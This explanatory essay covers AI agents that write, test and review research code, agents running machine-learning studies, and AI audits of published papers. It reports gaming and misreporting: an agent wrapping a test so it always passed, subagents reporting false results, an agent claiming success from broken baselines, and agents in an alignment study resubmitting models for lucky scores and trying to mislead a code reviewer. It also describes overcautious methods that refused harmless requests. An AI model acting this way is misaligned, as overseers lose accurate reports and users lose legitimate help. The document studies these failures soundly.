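One bug was in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work. Its function `numpy.random.wald` draws random numbers from a distribution that has only positive values, but rounding errors sometimes made the result negative. The agent could tell that a negative draw was wrong without knowing what the correct value was. NumPy's developers accepted a fix.

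The agent could also test code against a rule it was never meant to follow. It assumed that a function called `easter()` should always return a Sunday, and reported a bug when some Julian calendar dates fell on other days. The developers replied that this was intended. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* describes another run in which a test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. When the agent noticed this and removed the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a real bug.

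Two rules suit almost any script that averages scores. Shuffling the examples must leave the average unchanged, and so must including every example twice:

```python
scores = st.lists(st.integers(0, 100), min_size=1)

@given(scores, st.randoms())
def test_shuffle(xs, rnd):
    ys = xs.copy()
    rnd.shuffle(ys)
    assert math.isclose(average(ys), average(xs))

@given(scores)
def test_duplicate(xs):
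    assert math.isclose(average(xs + xs), average(xs))
```

Suppose `average` splits the scores into batches of four and returns the mean of the batch means. For the scores 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100, it returns (0 + 100) / 2 = 50, although the mean is 20. With the 100 moved to the front, it returns (25 + 0) / 2 = 12.5, so the shuffling test fails. A script that divides by 400 whatever the number of examples passes the shuffling test but fails the duplication test.

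Hypothesis mostly generates short lists, so the tests could miss the same bug in code with batches of 32. The researcher should use a small batch size in the test or ask Hypothesis for longer lists. The tests also pass if the function returns the median or always returns zero. One example with a known answer, such as a mean of 1 for the scores 0, 0 and 3, rules out both.

Standard errors need a different version of the duplication rule. In the example of 200 patients with three visits each, copying every row should leave the standard error at 0.71, because there are still only 200 patients. If a script counts rows instead of patients, its standard error would drop from 0.41 to 0.29.

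### Tests by the author of the code

Agents usually write tests along with the code, but if the model has misunderstood the task, its tests can contain the same mistake. An agent that wrote the eye study's strict inequality because it believed patients on the boundary should be left out might also write a test that expects them to be left out, and the test will pass. A researcher may mistakenly take a long list of passed tests as proof that the code is right.

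Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models solve short Python tasks. They kept wrong solutions that ran without crashing and, for each task, chose the fault that was hardest to detect. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code detected 14% of the faults, against 25% for tests written from the task description before any code existed. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the difference. The models were small or old, and choosing hard faults lowers both rates, but these are the kind of errors that a researcher is most likely to overlook.

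Much of the problem with tests written by models is in the expected answers. *Coding Triangle* (2025) compared how often models' solutions passed official tests and the models' own tests. Pass rates were up to 5% higher than on the official tests when a model chose the inputs and a correct program supplied the answers, and up to 40% higher when the model also supplied the answers. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives one reason for wrong answers. A model that sees buggy code can assume its behaviour is intended and write a test that requires it. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that supplying a written description of the intended behaviour helped only a little, and concluded that people still have to check the expected answers.

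A researcher can ask a model to write tests in a separate session that has the written description but not the code, and can work out a few expected answers by hand, including one on each boundary. Deliberately breaking the code, for instance by changing > to ≥, shows whether any test fails. The nuclear-software guidance in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* requires an independent human reviewer and does not accept an AI reviewer as a substitute.

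### Where the researchers' time went

In seven of the eight projects in the field report, people spent most of their effort on checking. These are some of the mistakes they dealt with:

| Project | What the agent got wrong | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| rustar-aligner | Several bugs that partly hid one another | Following single reads through both programs |
| RustQC | Small differences in numbers and formatting | Comparing output files with those of the old tools |
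| svb, a compression library | Simplified, incorrect methods, with tests that passed | Reading the code after each change |
| kuva, a plotting library | Overlapping labels and wrong axes | Looking at over 900 plots |
| bayesm's new sampler | Biased estimates of one parameter | Simulation-based calibration |

Comparing outputs can replace much of the code reading if the old program is a good reference. Ewels did not review RustQC line by line. The agents wrote a first version in days, but it took another month to get its output to match that of the old tools. The finished program does in about 15 minutes what took the old tools over 15 hours. The developer of svb also had existing files to test against, but found the wrong methods by reading the code.

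The tests also need to be checked. An early HelixForge test reported a data imbalance that its own sampling procedure had caused, and the agents responded by changing a program that had been correct.

The eighth project, a speed-up of a program that simulates sequencing reads, needed almost no human work after the first prompt. The agent made small local changes, and the new output had to match the old byte for byte. Rewriting the main part of bayesm, where each function could also be compared with an original, took less than five hours of an engineer's time. The serious errors came in the extensions, where the agents had to make choices that the original's output did not determine.

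## AI agents that ran whole machine-learning studies

An agent that runs a whole study has to decide what to measure, which data to use and when the evidence is strong enough. AlphaLab's agents made these decisions for forecasting models, which were ranked by a single error score, and a physicist checked the work of Schwartz's agent. Three 2026 studies tested agents on research into AI models themselves, with very different results.

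### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at a solution, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The idea came from coauthors at the UK AI Security Institute, according to the project's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

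One question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. It was how to detect a drop in such a model's accuracy on new data before the correct answers are known, using something that other kinds of model lack.

Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with rented GPUs, open internet access and $3,000 for model calls. It ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program that lets a model use tools and hand tasks to other AI agents, called subagents. People intervened to work around a bug in OpenClaw, extend the original five-day deadline and ask for a more readable draft.

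The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and supplied code to reproduce their results. The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents caught most of the known faults in their code and results, but the faults in their experiments reached the final papers:

| Fault | Where it lay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing | Code | The agent found the cause and fixed it |
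| A statistical error seemed to reverse the main finding on a second model | Code | The agent found it by spot-checking |
| Subagents reported false results five times | Reporting | The main agent caught all five, as its instructions told it to check their work |
| Five personality traits picked by hand | Experiment | Stayed in the paper |
| Personality measured by counting words from a list | Experiment | Stayed in the paper |
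| Alarm tested mainly on artificial changes to the data | Experiment | Stayed in the paper |
| A general claim drawn from a few failed attempts | Reasoning | Stayed in the paper |

The agent fine-tuned a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting how many of the model's words were on a list for it. The code worked but measured the wrong thing, because a model could score as more cheerful just by picking up the word "wonderful" from the training text. David Africa, who reviewed this paper, called the measure potentially circular.

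In the alarm paper, the agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none helped and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, although in Nguyen's experience these particular signals don't work. The measurements were therefore probably right, but the conclusion didn't follow from them. The agent also proposed a simpler alarm, whose AUC was 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and only 0.60 on real ones. It claimed that this alarm beat two published methods, but it had rewritten one of them even though the original code was public. Nguyen asked for a comparison of the rewrite with the original, because errors in the rewrite could have made the published method look worse than it is.

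The agents had received most of these criticisms before they finished. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, and their own review subagent never recommended acceptance. It pointed out, for instance, that failing with six hand-designed statistics does not prove that nothing can work. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response. They could have started again, since each had spent less than half of its model budget. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

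Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. The agent found a dataset with real changes, but it ran too few experiments and contributed nothing new. It spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Each reviewer had also already answered the research question in a different way. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team published the reviews and offered other experts the material to judge for themselves. The team also searched the agents' code for cheating and found none, but that search might not reveal silent errors.

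### One paper from four attempts

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to automate more of the process, including choosing the question. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments and judged the results, while Claude Code wrote and ran the code and drafted the paper. Four ideas entered the full pipeline, and one became a finished paper.

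The first failed study was about teaching programs to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi. The coding agent put a simplified version in one file and called it a skeleton. It also kept going back to an outdated version of the game's software, despite instructions to use a newer one. When an unrelated error appeared, it blamed the newer version and restored the old one.

The second idea was to combine a planning method with a model of an unpredictable environment. Training was so slow that the program completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour. The agent replaced the planning method with a standard one, so the experiment no longer tested the idea.

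The third was a new training loss for Dreamer, a program that learns to act by predicting what will happen next. The agent rewrote Dreamer and accidentally replaced the rewards with zeros, so the part that evaluates actions had nothing to learn from. A call to `.detach()`, which cuts a calculation off from training, also stopped the new loss from reaching the part of the network it was meant to improve. The baseline scored 95% below published results. The agent still reported success because the new method matched the baseline, but two broken programs can easily get similar scores.

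Simple checks would have caught these errors. Printing the rewards reveals the zeros. Computing the gradient of the new loss by itself shows whether the loss reaches the intended weights, since a zero or missing gradient means it doesn't. Comparing the baseline with its published score tests the setup as a whole but can't detect a fault that affects only the new method.

The idea that succeeded concerned detecting jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The pipeline asked a model the same question several times, grouped the answers by meaning and computed the entropy −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Three refusals, one harmful answer and one evasive answer give 0.95, while five identical refusals give 0. The hypothesis was that jailbreaks would make the answers inconsistent and raise the entropy. Instead, well-trained models often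 gave nearly identical refusals, and the detector missed 85% to 98% of the jailbreaks. The pipeline then changed its research question to why the method fails.

Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper along with 47 others from 254 valid submissions. Most of its four reviewers, three AI and one human, rated it a borderline accept. Trehan and Chopra had picked the paper's idea because it looked feasible. They had to point out degenerate results that the pipeline had missed and tone down the draft's claims. The coding models date from 2025 and each idea had only one or two runs, so the study is better evidence of how such projects fail than of how often they fail.

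### Correct code and a valid experiment

Code is correct if it does what the plan requires, while an experiment is valid if its result depends on whether the hypothesis is true. The planning idea is an example of how an experiment can fail even if someone fixes the code.

The agent tested the hypothesis that the new planner would avoid disasters better than existing methods. It used FrozenLake, a small game in which a program has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. Both the new planner and the baseline had a catastrophe rate of 0.0. The baseline's rate was already as low as possible, so the experiment could not have shown an improvement even if the idea worked.

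The usual code checks would not reveal this, because the game could run correctly, a second implementation could give the same numbers, and the tests could all pass. Running the baseline first would have been enough to reveal it. If the baseline never falls in 100 attempts, its true fall rate is probably below 3%, since a program that falls 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 100 attempts without a fall.

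Even a true fall rate of 3% would leave little room for improvement. A study would need about 1,500 attempts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 3% to 1.5%. On a harder map where the baseline falls in 40% of attempts, about 80 attempts per method are enough to detect a drop to 20% with the same probability. These figures account only for chance variation between attempts. The agent trained with a single random seed, so it also could not have distinguished a better method from a lucky training run.

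A researcher can catch this problem at the planning stage by asking the agent to write down the result it expects if the idea works and the result it expects if it doesn't. If the two are the same, the experiment needs to change. The agent's predictions can be wrong, so the baseline run is still necessary.

### Guarding against gains in the score alone

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the measurable goal of training small open models out of ten bad behaviours, such as deception, agreeing with users' mistakes and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents searched for methods in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method they tried had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

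Three to five public benchmarks measured each behaviour. If the untrained model scores b and the trained model scores s, the method closes (s − b)/(1 − b) of the gap to a perfect score of 1. For example, a rise from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap.

An agent can raise such a score without fixing the behaviour. In the hypothetical study of users' wrong answers, a model that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score. The team would notice only if it also tested messages in which the user is right. Chen and colleagues took several precautions:

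- They ranked methods by the geometric mean of the gaps closed. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 0% has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent cannot win by improving only some of the benchmarks.
- They never showed the agents any benchmark examples. A separate program scored each trained model and returned only the totals. It also held the data for one further benchmark per behaviour, which the agents' user account could not read.
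- They rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.
- A second AI model read the code before training. It blocked methods that used benchmark data or text written by a more capable model, and another check compared the code with the agent's description of the method. The agents had to write these descriptions before seeing any results.

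The test of general abilities was fairly loose, because it rejected a method only if the 95% intervals before and after training did not overlap. For example, if a model follows 75% of 200 instructions before training and 63% afterwards, the intervals are about 69% to 81% and 56% to 70%. These overlap, so the method passes despite a loss of 12 points. In the real runs, the instruction-following score fell for all ten selected methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

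Some agents also tried to cheat. An AI monitor read the transcripts and found attempts for 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model in case it scored higher by chance. Others copied the format of a benchmark into the training data or tried to mislead the code reviewer. One lucky resubmission reached the top three for its behaviour, but none of the final methods came from cheating. Anthropic, which published a summary of the study, thinks the monitor caught most attempts because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, and warns that future models might not reveal them.

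### What the held-out tests found

For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the benchmark the agents had never seen. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin flip, this would happen about one time in a thousand. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Some of the held-out benchmarks were more demanding than others. The test for power seeking used new games from a benchmark the agents had already trained against. The test for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, took place in a new setting in which the model uses tools. Success in a new setting is stronger evidence that the behaviour changed.

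Chen and colleagues also had a team of agents work on prompt injection with only one scored benchmark. The team's best method looked successful on that benchmark, where it closed 70.9% of the gap. But it closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark, and on a third the figure was −11.9%, meaning the trained model did worse than before.

In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, many of the agents' methods inflated a single score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. On one benchmark, methods that failed a separate test for excessive refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst cases, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

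The researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so its scores were less independent. They then tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and an AI judge rates the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every audit.

Petri's deception scores, where lower is better, only partly matched the ranking. The untrained model scored 7.5, the winner 5.7 and a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4. The difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. The bottom-ranked method scored 8.1, worse than the untrained model, although its benchmark score was slightly positive.

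In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to fix an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. This time the agent optimised the Petri score itself, so the score could not also serve as a held-out test. Other checks rejected models that refused more harmless requests or were more aware of being tested.

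### Why the comparison with 28 researchers is not direct

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose training methods for seven of the ten behaviours. Each participant had already written a paper on at least one of the behaviours and had up to eight hours per idea. The team implemented the participants' 30 ideas and scored them in the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method scored higher than the participants' ideas on all seven behaviours.

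However, the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. Because the score is a geometric mean, an idea that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero, so first drafts do badly. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea passed the ability tests with a score above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

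Anthropic's chart for deception compares the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the gap, with the average of the human ideas, which closed 20%. This makes the difference look especially large. According to the same summary, the agents' best method was 20% ahead of the best human idea, so that idea must have closed well over half of the gap. Chen and colleagues interpret the result as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people then refining those methods.

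### What a program could check

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did well in this study and badly on the two unpublished questions. The agent software and the budgets differed, but so did the kind of task:

| Task | What a program could check | What needed an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Two unpublished questions | Whether the jobs ran and the paper met the page limit | Whether the data suited the question and the conclusion followed |
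| Four ideas from the pipeline | Zero rewards, a baseline far below published scores, no falls in the game | Whether a claim was new and a result meaningful |
| Ten bad behaviours | Benchmark scores, general abilities, excessive refusals, held-out performance | Which behaviours to study and whether the benchmarks measured them |

For the ten behaviours, the experts did much of their work before the search began. They accepted a benchmark only after reading about 25 of its examples and 25 model answers. They also required the untrained model to score between 0.05 and 0.9, to leave room for improvement and exclude tests that were too hard. This rule would have rejected a baseline that never falls in FrozenLake, which shows that a program can check part of an experiment's validity once someone has thought of the rule.

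A held-out test doesn't help decide what to study, and it can't reveal a harm that nobody measured. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to behaviours that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and some failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark. The study also did not test whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks.

AI reviewers might take over some of the experts' work. In the pipeline, an AI evaluator recognised that FrozenLake could not test the hypothesis, but only after the experiment had run. On the unpublished questions, AI reviewers raised many of the experts' criticisms but mixed the decisive ones in with minor complaints. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts. Because both final papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the stricter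 AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected anything.

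## AI as the checker: 872 claimed errors in astrophysics papers

Experts can judge an AI reviewer by checking what it flags. In November 2026 the physicist and entrepreneur Casey Handmer said on X that an audit with Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey of the University of Virginia to look at a few of them. Durrett (*In defense of astrophysics*, 2026) concludes that many of the supposed errors are the AI's own mistakes, and that experts spotted these mistakes quickly.

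The 872 errors also come from far fewer papers than the announcement suggests:

| Step of the audit | Papers |
|---|---|
| Indexed | about 150,000 |
| Screened for surface signs of trouble | 50,269 |
| Checked in detail | 659 |

The screening looked for retractions, text shared between papers, leftover chatbot phrases, forgotten "TODO" notes and the stock language of paper mills, which sell fabricated papers. It found very little, and it did not test the physics. The detailed check covered the 200 most-cited papers and another 459 that Handmer added later. The 872 claimed errors average 1.3 per paper, but we can't infer from this how common errors are in the whole field, because the selection started from the most-cited papers.

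### A disputed calibration and a sum of momenta

The first claim on the list concerns a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues on the metallicity of galaxies, the share of their matter in elements heavier than helium. Galaxies with more stars tend to have a higher metallicity, and this relation changes over cosmic time. The paper reported that its simulations of this change agreed with observations.

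Astronomers can't measure metallicity directly in most galaxies, so they estimate it from the brightness of certain colours in the galaxy's light. The formula they use is called a calibration, and different calibrations give different values for the same galaxy. If one calibration gives values twice as high as another, using one for nearby galaxies and the other for distant ones would make their metallicities appear to differ by a factor of two even if they were the same. Claude objected that the agreement in the paper depended on mixing calibrations in this way.

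The concern is reasonable in principle. Torrey thought "simulations match observations" was perhaps a generous description, but one supported by evidence and not an error. He found Claude's correction barely readable. It also relied heavily on a single calibration, PP04, although astronomers generally avoid depending on any one calibration because each is uncertain. Torrey had no obvious reason to defend the paper, since he co-wrote one of the studies the audit lists as critical of the paper's claim.

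The fourth claim is about a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues on simulating supernovae. An exploding star throws out matter in all directions, so the momenta should cancel. A simulation divides the momentum among the neighbouring parcels of gas, then multiplies it by a boost factor to represent effects too small to resolve. According to Claude, the code boosts each neighbour separately, which breaks the exact conservation of momentum that the paper claims.

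For example, suppose two neighbours on opposite sides of an explosion receive momenta of +1 and −1, which add up to zero. If the boost multiplies one by 2 and the other by 3, they end up with +2 and −3, and the explosion pushes the whole region sideways. Unlike the dispute over calibrations, this one can be settled by adding up the momenta in the code for one explosion, then checking whether the paper's claim of exactness refers to the momenta before or after the boost.

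Handmer does not appear to have published a reply to Durrett. Torrey chose papers he already knew and looked at only a few claims, so nobody can use his checks to estimate how many of the 872 claims are wrong. A random sample could have provided that estimate. If experts checked 100 random claims and confirmed 60, the 95% interval would be 50% to 69%, or roughly 440 to 600 real errors among the 872.

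An audit of economics papers led to a similar dispute at about the same time. Anonymous auditors used AI tools to check 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose estimates of wealth concentration are used in debates about taxing the rich. They reported 147 serious problems. The policy researcher Pielke writes in *The Coming Replication Revolution* that the auditors classed 94 of these as "major contested choices" and 53 as major defects, and concluded that none overturned a core result outright. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and pointed out that it appeared six days before California voted on a wealth tax. The auditors published their findings but not their code or data, so others can't rerun the audit.

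Separating contested choices from defects was sensible. The metallicity claim probably belongs with the choices, but Handmer counted it among the major errors in the announcement.

### Precision, recall and expert time

A reviewer's precision is the share of its flags that are real errors, and its recall is the share of the real errors that it flags. Flagging more can raise recall but usually lowers precision.

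Suppose a research project contains 20 errors, and an expert needs 20 minutes to decide whether a flag is real. Two AI reviewers examine the project:

| | Reviewer that flags freely | Reviewer that flags sparingly |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 100 | 12 |
| Real errors among them | 15 | 9 |
| Precision | 15% | 75% |
| Recall | 75% | 45% |
| Expert time | 33 hours | 4 hours |
| Expert time per real error | 2.2 hours | 27 minutes |

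Checking the 88 extra flags finds six more errors and takes 29 hours, or nearly five hours per error. That time is well spent if one of the errors would have reversed the main result, but not if all six are typing mistakes in an appendix.

Precision also depends on how many errors the project contains. In a better project with only 4 errors, the free-flagging reviewer would find 3 at the same recall. If it still raised 85 false alarms, its precision would drop to 3.4%. So a reviewer that was useful on a rough first draft can waste an expert's time on the finished code.

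When errors are very rare, even a tiny false alarm rate can make a tool flag more correct items than real errors. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) reports that researchers at Columbia University's School of Nursing searched 21.6 million references in science and engineering papers for citations of works that don't exist. Their tool flagged 1,135 references. Two experts examined a random sample of 400 flags and confirmed 85.8%, which suggests about 970 real cases and 160 false alarms. If the tool had wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 real references, it would have raised about 2,160 false alarms, and about 31% of its flags would have been correct.

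Looking up a cited title in a database is much easier than judging an argument about galaxies. But any auditor can check a sample of 400, as the Columbia team did, and that takes the same amount of work whether the tool raised 1,000 flags or 100,000.

### What AI checkers found in machine-learning papers

A Stanford-led team built a checker on GPT-5 and ran it on papers from leading AI conferences and journals (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025, *To Err Is Human*). The checker looked only for objective errors, such as wrong formulas, calculations and figures, and ignored novelty and importance. It flagged an average of 3.8 errors per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Human experts reviewed 316 of the checker's flags and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

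The team found most of the errors relatively minor. According to the Chinese news report *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), 54% of the errors were in mathematics or formulas, and 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers had at least one error that could affect how readers interpret the results.

The report's headline, that 99.2% of the papers have problems, is much less informative. The checker raised 4.7 flags per paper on average, and at 83.2% precision, about 0.8 of those are false alarms. If false alarms occurred at random and at the same rate in flawless papers, the checker would flag 55% of flawless papers. The share of papers with at least one flag therefore mostly reflects how many flags the checker raises.

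The rise over time is harder to dismiss, because the same checker examined the papers from every year. If its precision was the same each year, real errors rose from about 3.2 to 4.9 per paper. Longer papers could explain some of the increase. If the average length had grown from 20 to 31 pages, for instance, errors per page would have stayed about the same. The counts also leave out every error the checker missed.

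Rerunning experiments is a more demanding check. SAI Labs, a company that audits research, had AI agents go through all 168 papers that the machine-learning conference ICML selected for oral presentation in 2026. The agents extracted each paper's claims, downloaded its materials and repeated the experiments where they could. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, 34 had more than 40% of their claims reproduced and only 8 had more than 80%. (Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* gives the lower threshold as more than two claims, but Inc. Russia also puts it at more than two in five.)

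A failed rerun does not show that a claim is false. 程 lists causes such as missing files and incompatible software, and four papers relied on models that are no longer online. An agent can also fail through its own mistakes. To separate these causes, someone could first have the agents rerun papers that people have already reproduced. If the agents confirmed only 70% of the claims in those papers, a score of 70% elsewhere would not be suspicious.

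Some of the discrepancies were specific enough for anyone to check. One paper's selling point was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%, about eight times as many. Another contained a table on the reliability of an AI judge, but the published code included neither the judge nor any script that could produce the table.

Researchers can also use a checker before they publish. Qazinform reports that in a survey of 733 people who had submitted papers to ICML 2026, 35% said Google's Paper Assistant Tool had identified errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said its comments had led them to run more experiments. Authors know their own work, so their judgment that an error was real deserves some weight. But an author who received one correct flag would give the same answer whether or not the tool had also raised nine false ones. The survey therefore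 measures neither precision nor recall, although the extra experiments suggest that many authors took the comments seriously.

An AI model's predicted boiling points led Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, to errors in a reference database that chemists have used for over 75 years. He noticed that the predictions disagreed with the database and thought the model was wrong until he checked the original publications.

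### Errors that someone already knows about

Measuring recall requires a complete list of a paper's errors, and nobody has one for published papers. Researchers can instead plant errors. For *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), Liu and Shah wrote 13 short computer-science papers with one deliberate error in each and asked GPT-4 to find the errors. It found 7, according to the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). With so few papers, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from 29% to 77%.

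Newer models have done far better on clinical trials. A team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California reused a 2008 experiment in which 607 human reviewers assessed three papers with planted methodological errors, such as a flawed method of randomizing patients. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that the reviewers caught 27% of the errors, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught 96% and the weakest of the 15 models caught more than half. In further tests on 58 trials published in 2026, the best result was 99%.

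The human figure may be too low. Nobody had asked the reviewers in 2008 to list every fault, and some may have stopped at the first one that justified rejection. Nihar Shah, one of the two researchers behind the GPT-4 test, called the comparison a little unfair because a language model does not stop looking. The models can also draw on today's guidelines for clinical trials. False alarms matter as well as the catch rate, since a reviewer that objected to every sentence would catch 100% of the errors.

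Real errors seem to be harder to find than planted ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes a test on 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. No model found more than about 21% of the errors, and no more than about 6% of any model's flags matched a listed error. The true precision may be higher because a flag for a real but unlisted error counted as false. The models date from early 2025, so their age explains part of the gap between them and Claude Opus 5.5. Planted faults are also more likely to break a textbook rule, whereas these errors had got past the authors and reviewers.

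The economist Alexis Akira Toda tested AI models on four published theory papers with known errors. Summarised Essays' *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) reports that no model located a true error without substantial help from a person. With that help, ChatGPT Pro 5.5 constructed valid counterexamples to a result from 1985 and, for another paper, found a more elegant proof than the one in its author's published correction.

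### Reviewing one's own code with a model

A researcher should start the review in a fresh session, without the conversation in which an agent wrote the code. The reviewer needs the study's written plan, which states what the code should do, but not the agent's account of what the code does, which may be misleading. That account includes the comments in the code. In Python, `ast.unparse(ast.parse(code))` removes the comments but keeps docstrings, the descriptions at the start of functions.

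This advice is based mainly on the experience of individual users such as Greenblatt and Rosidi. A fresh session also doesn't correct a misunderstanding that the model has in every session. In the physics project, even three models from different companies missed the same terms.

The researcher can also ask for a failing test instead of an opinion. The reviewer might write "the accuracy function may mishandle missing answers", which could take half an hour to investigate. A test takes seconds to run:

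```python
def test_blank_answer_counts_as_wrong():
    given = ["5", "", "7", "9"]
    correct = ["5", "6", "7", "8"]
    assert accuracy(given, correct) == 0.5
```

If the script drops blank answers, it returns 2/3 and the test fails. The failure shows what the code does, but the code is wrong only if the study's plan counts a blank as a wrong answer. Someone may have chosen to drop blanks for good reasons, as with the choice of calibration for galaxies.

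The best evidence for asking for tests comes from mathematics, where a counterexample serves the same purpose. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen papers in his field. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and all five were real, including one in the proof of a theorem he had published. He can confirm in minutes that a lemma fails for n = 2, whereas verifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Five out of five is a small sample (the Wilson interval is 57% to 100%), and he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed.

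AI checking has been less reliable in software, where nearly half of the sampled bug reports from Claude's property-based tests were invalid, even though they came with code to demonstrate the bug. Some serious faults also don't produce a failing test. For example, a script can run without errors on a game that the baseline never loses, or apply a linear regression to data with extreme outliers. The reviewer should therefore list suspected faults of this kind separately, so the researcher can read them as questions about the design.

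Planting errors shows how much a particular reviewer catches in a particular kind of code. The program below makes copies of a script with one fault in each:

```python
faults = [
    (">= 90", "> 90"),                    # drops boundary patients
    (".shift(24)", ".shift(1)"),          # uses future values
    ("sqrt(n_patients)", "sqrt(n_rows)"), # counts visits as patients
]
source = Path("analysis.py").read_text()
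for i, (right, wrong) in enumerate(faults):
    assert source.count(right) == 1
    folder = Path(f"review/{i:02d}")
    folder.mkdir(parents=True)
    (folder / "analysis.py").write_text(source.replace(right, wrong))
```

The assertion ensures that each copy differs from the original in exactly one place. The researcher should run every copy to confirm that it finishes and that its result changes, then give each one to a new session that cannot open the original or the Git history, where a single command would reveal the change. The set should also include a few unmodified copies to show how many flags the reviewer raises without a planted change. The same flag will come up in many copies, but the researcher needs to investigate it only once.

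Suppose the researcher plants 20 faults and the reviewer finds 14. Its recall is 70%, with an interval of 48% to 85%. If the reviewer also found 7 real errors in the original script, the script probably contained about 10, so about 3 remain. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, but they are probably harder. For example, planting a fault by changing `n_patients` to `n_rows` leaves an unused variable, which a reviewer can notice without understanding the statistics. The researcher also can't plant kinds of error they haven't thought of.

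The same copies can test the advice about fresh sessions. The researcher has each copy reviewed twice, once with the original agent's explanation and once without, and counts the faults found each way. With 20 faults, finding 14 one way and 11 the other could easily be chance, so a convincing comparison needs more copies or a much larger difference.

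## Does reviewing code teach less than writing it? The trials

A researcher has to understand a script to judge an AI reviewer's flags or plant faults in it. Programmers used to gain much of that understanding by writing the code. When an agent writes it, the researcher mostly prompts and reviews, which may teach less. Researchers have begun to test this by measuring comprehension, meaning how well a person can say what a piece of code does and predict the effect of changing it.

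*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that none of the 95 code comprehension experiments covered by an earlier survey tested people on code they had written themselves.

### Learning a library with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a server. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search.

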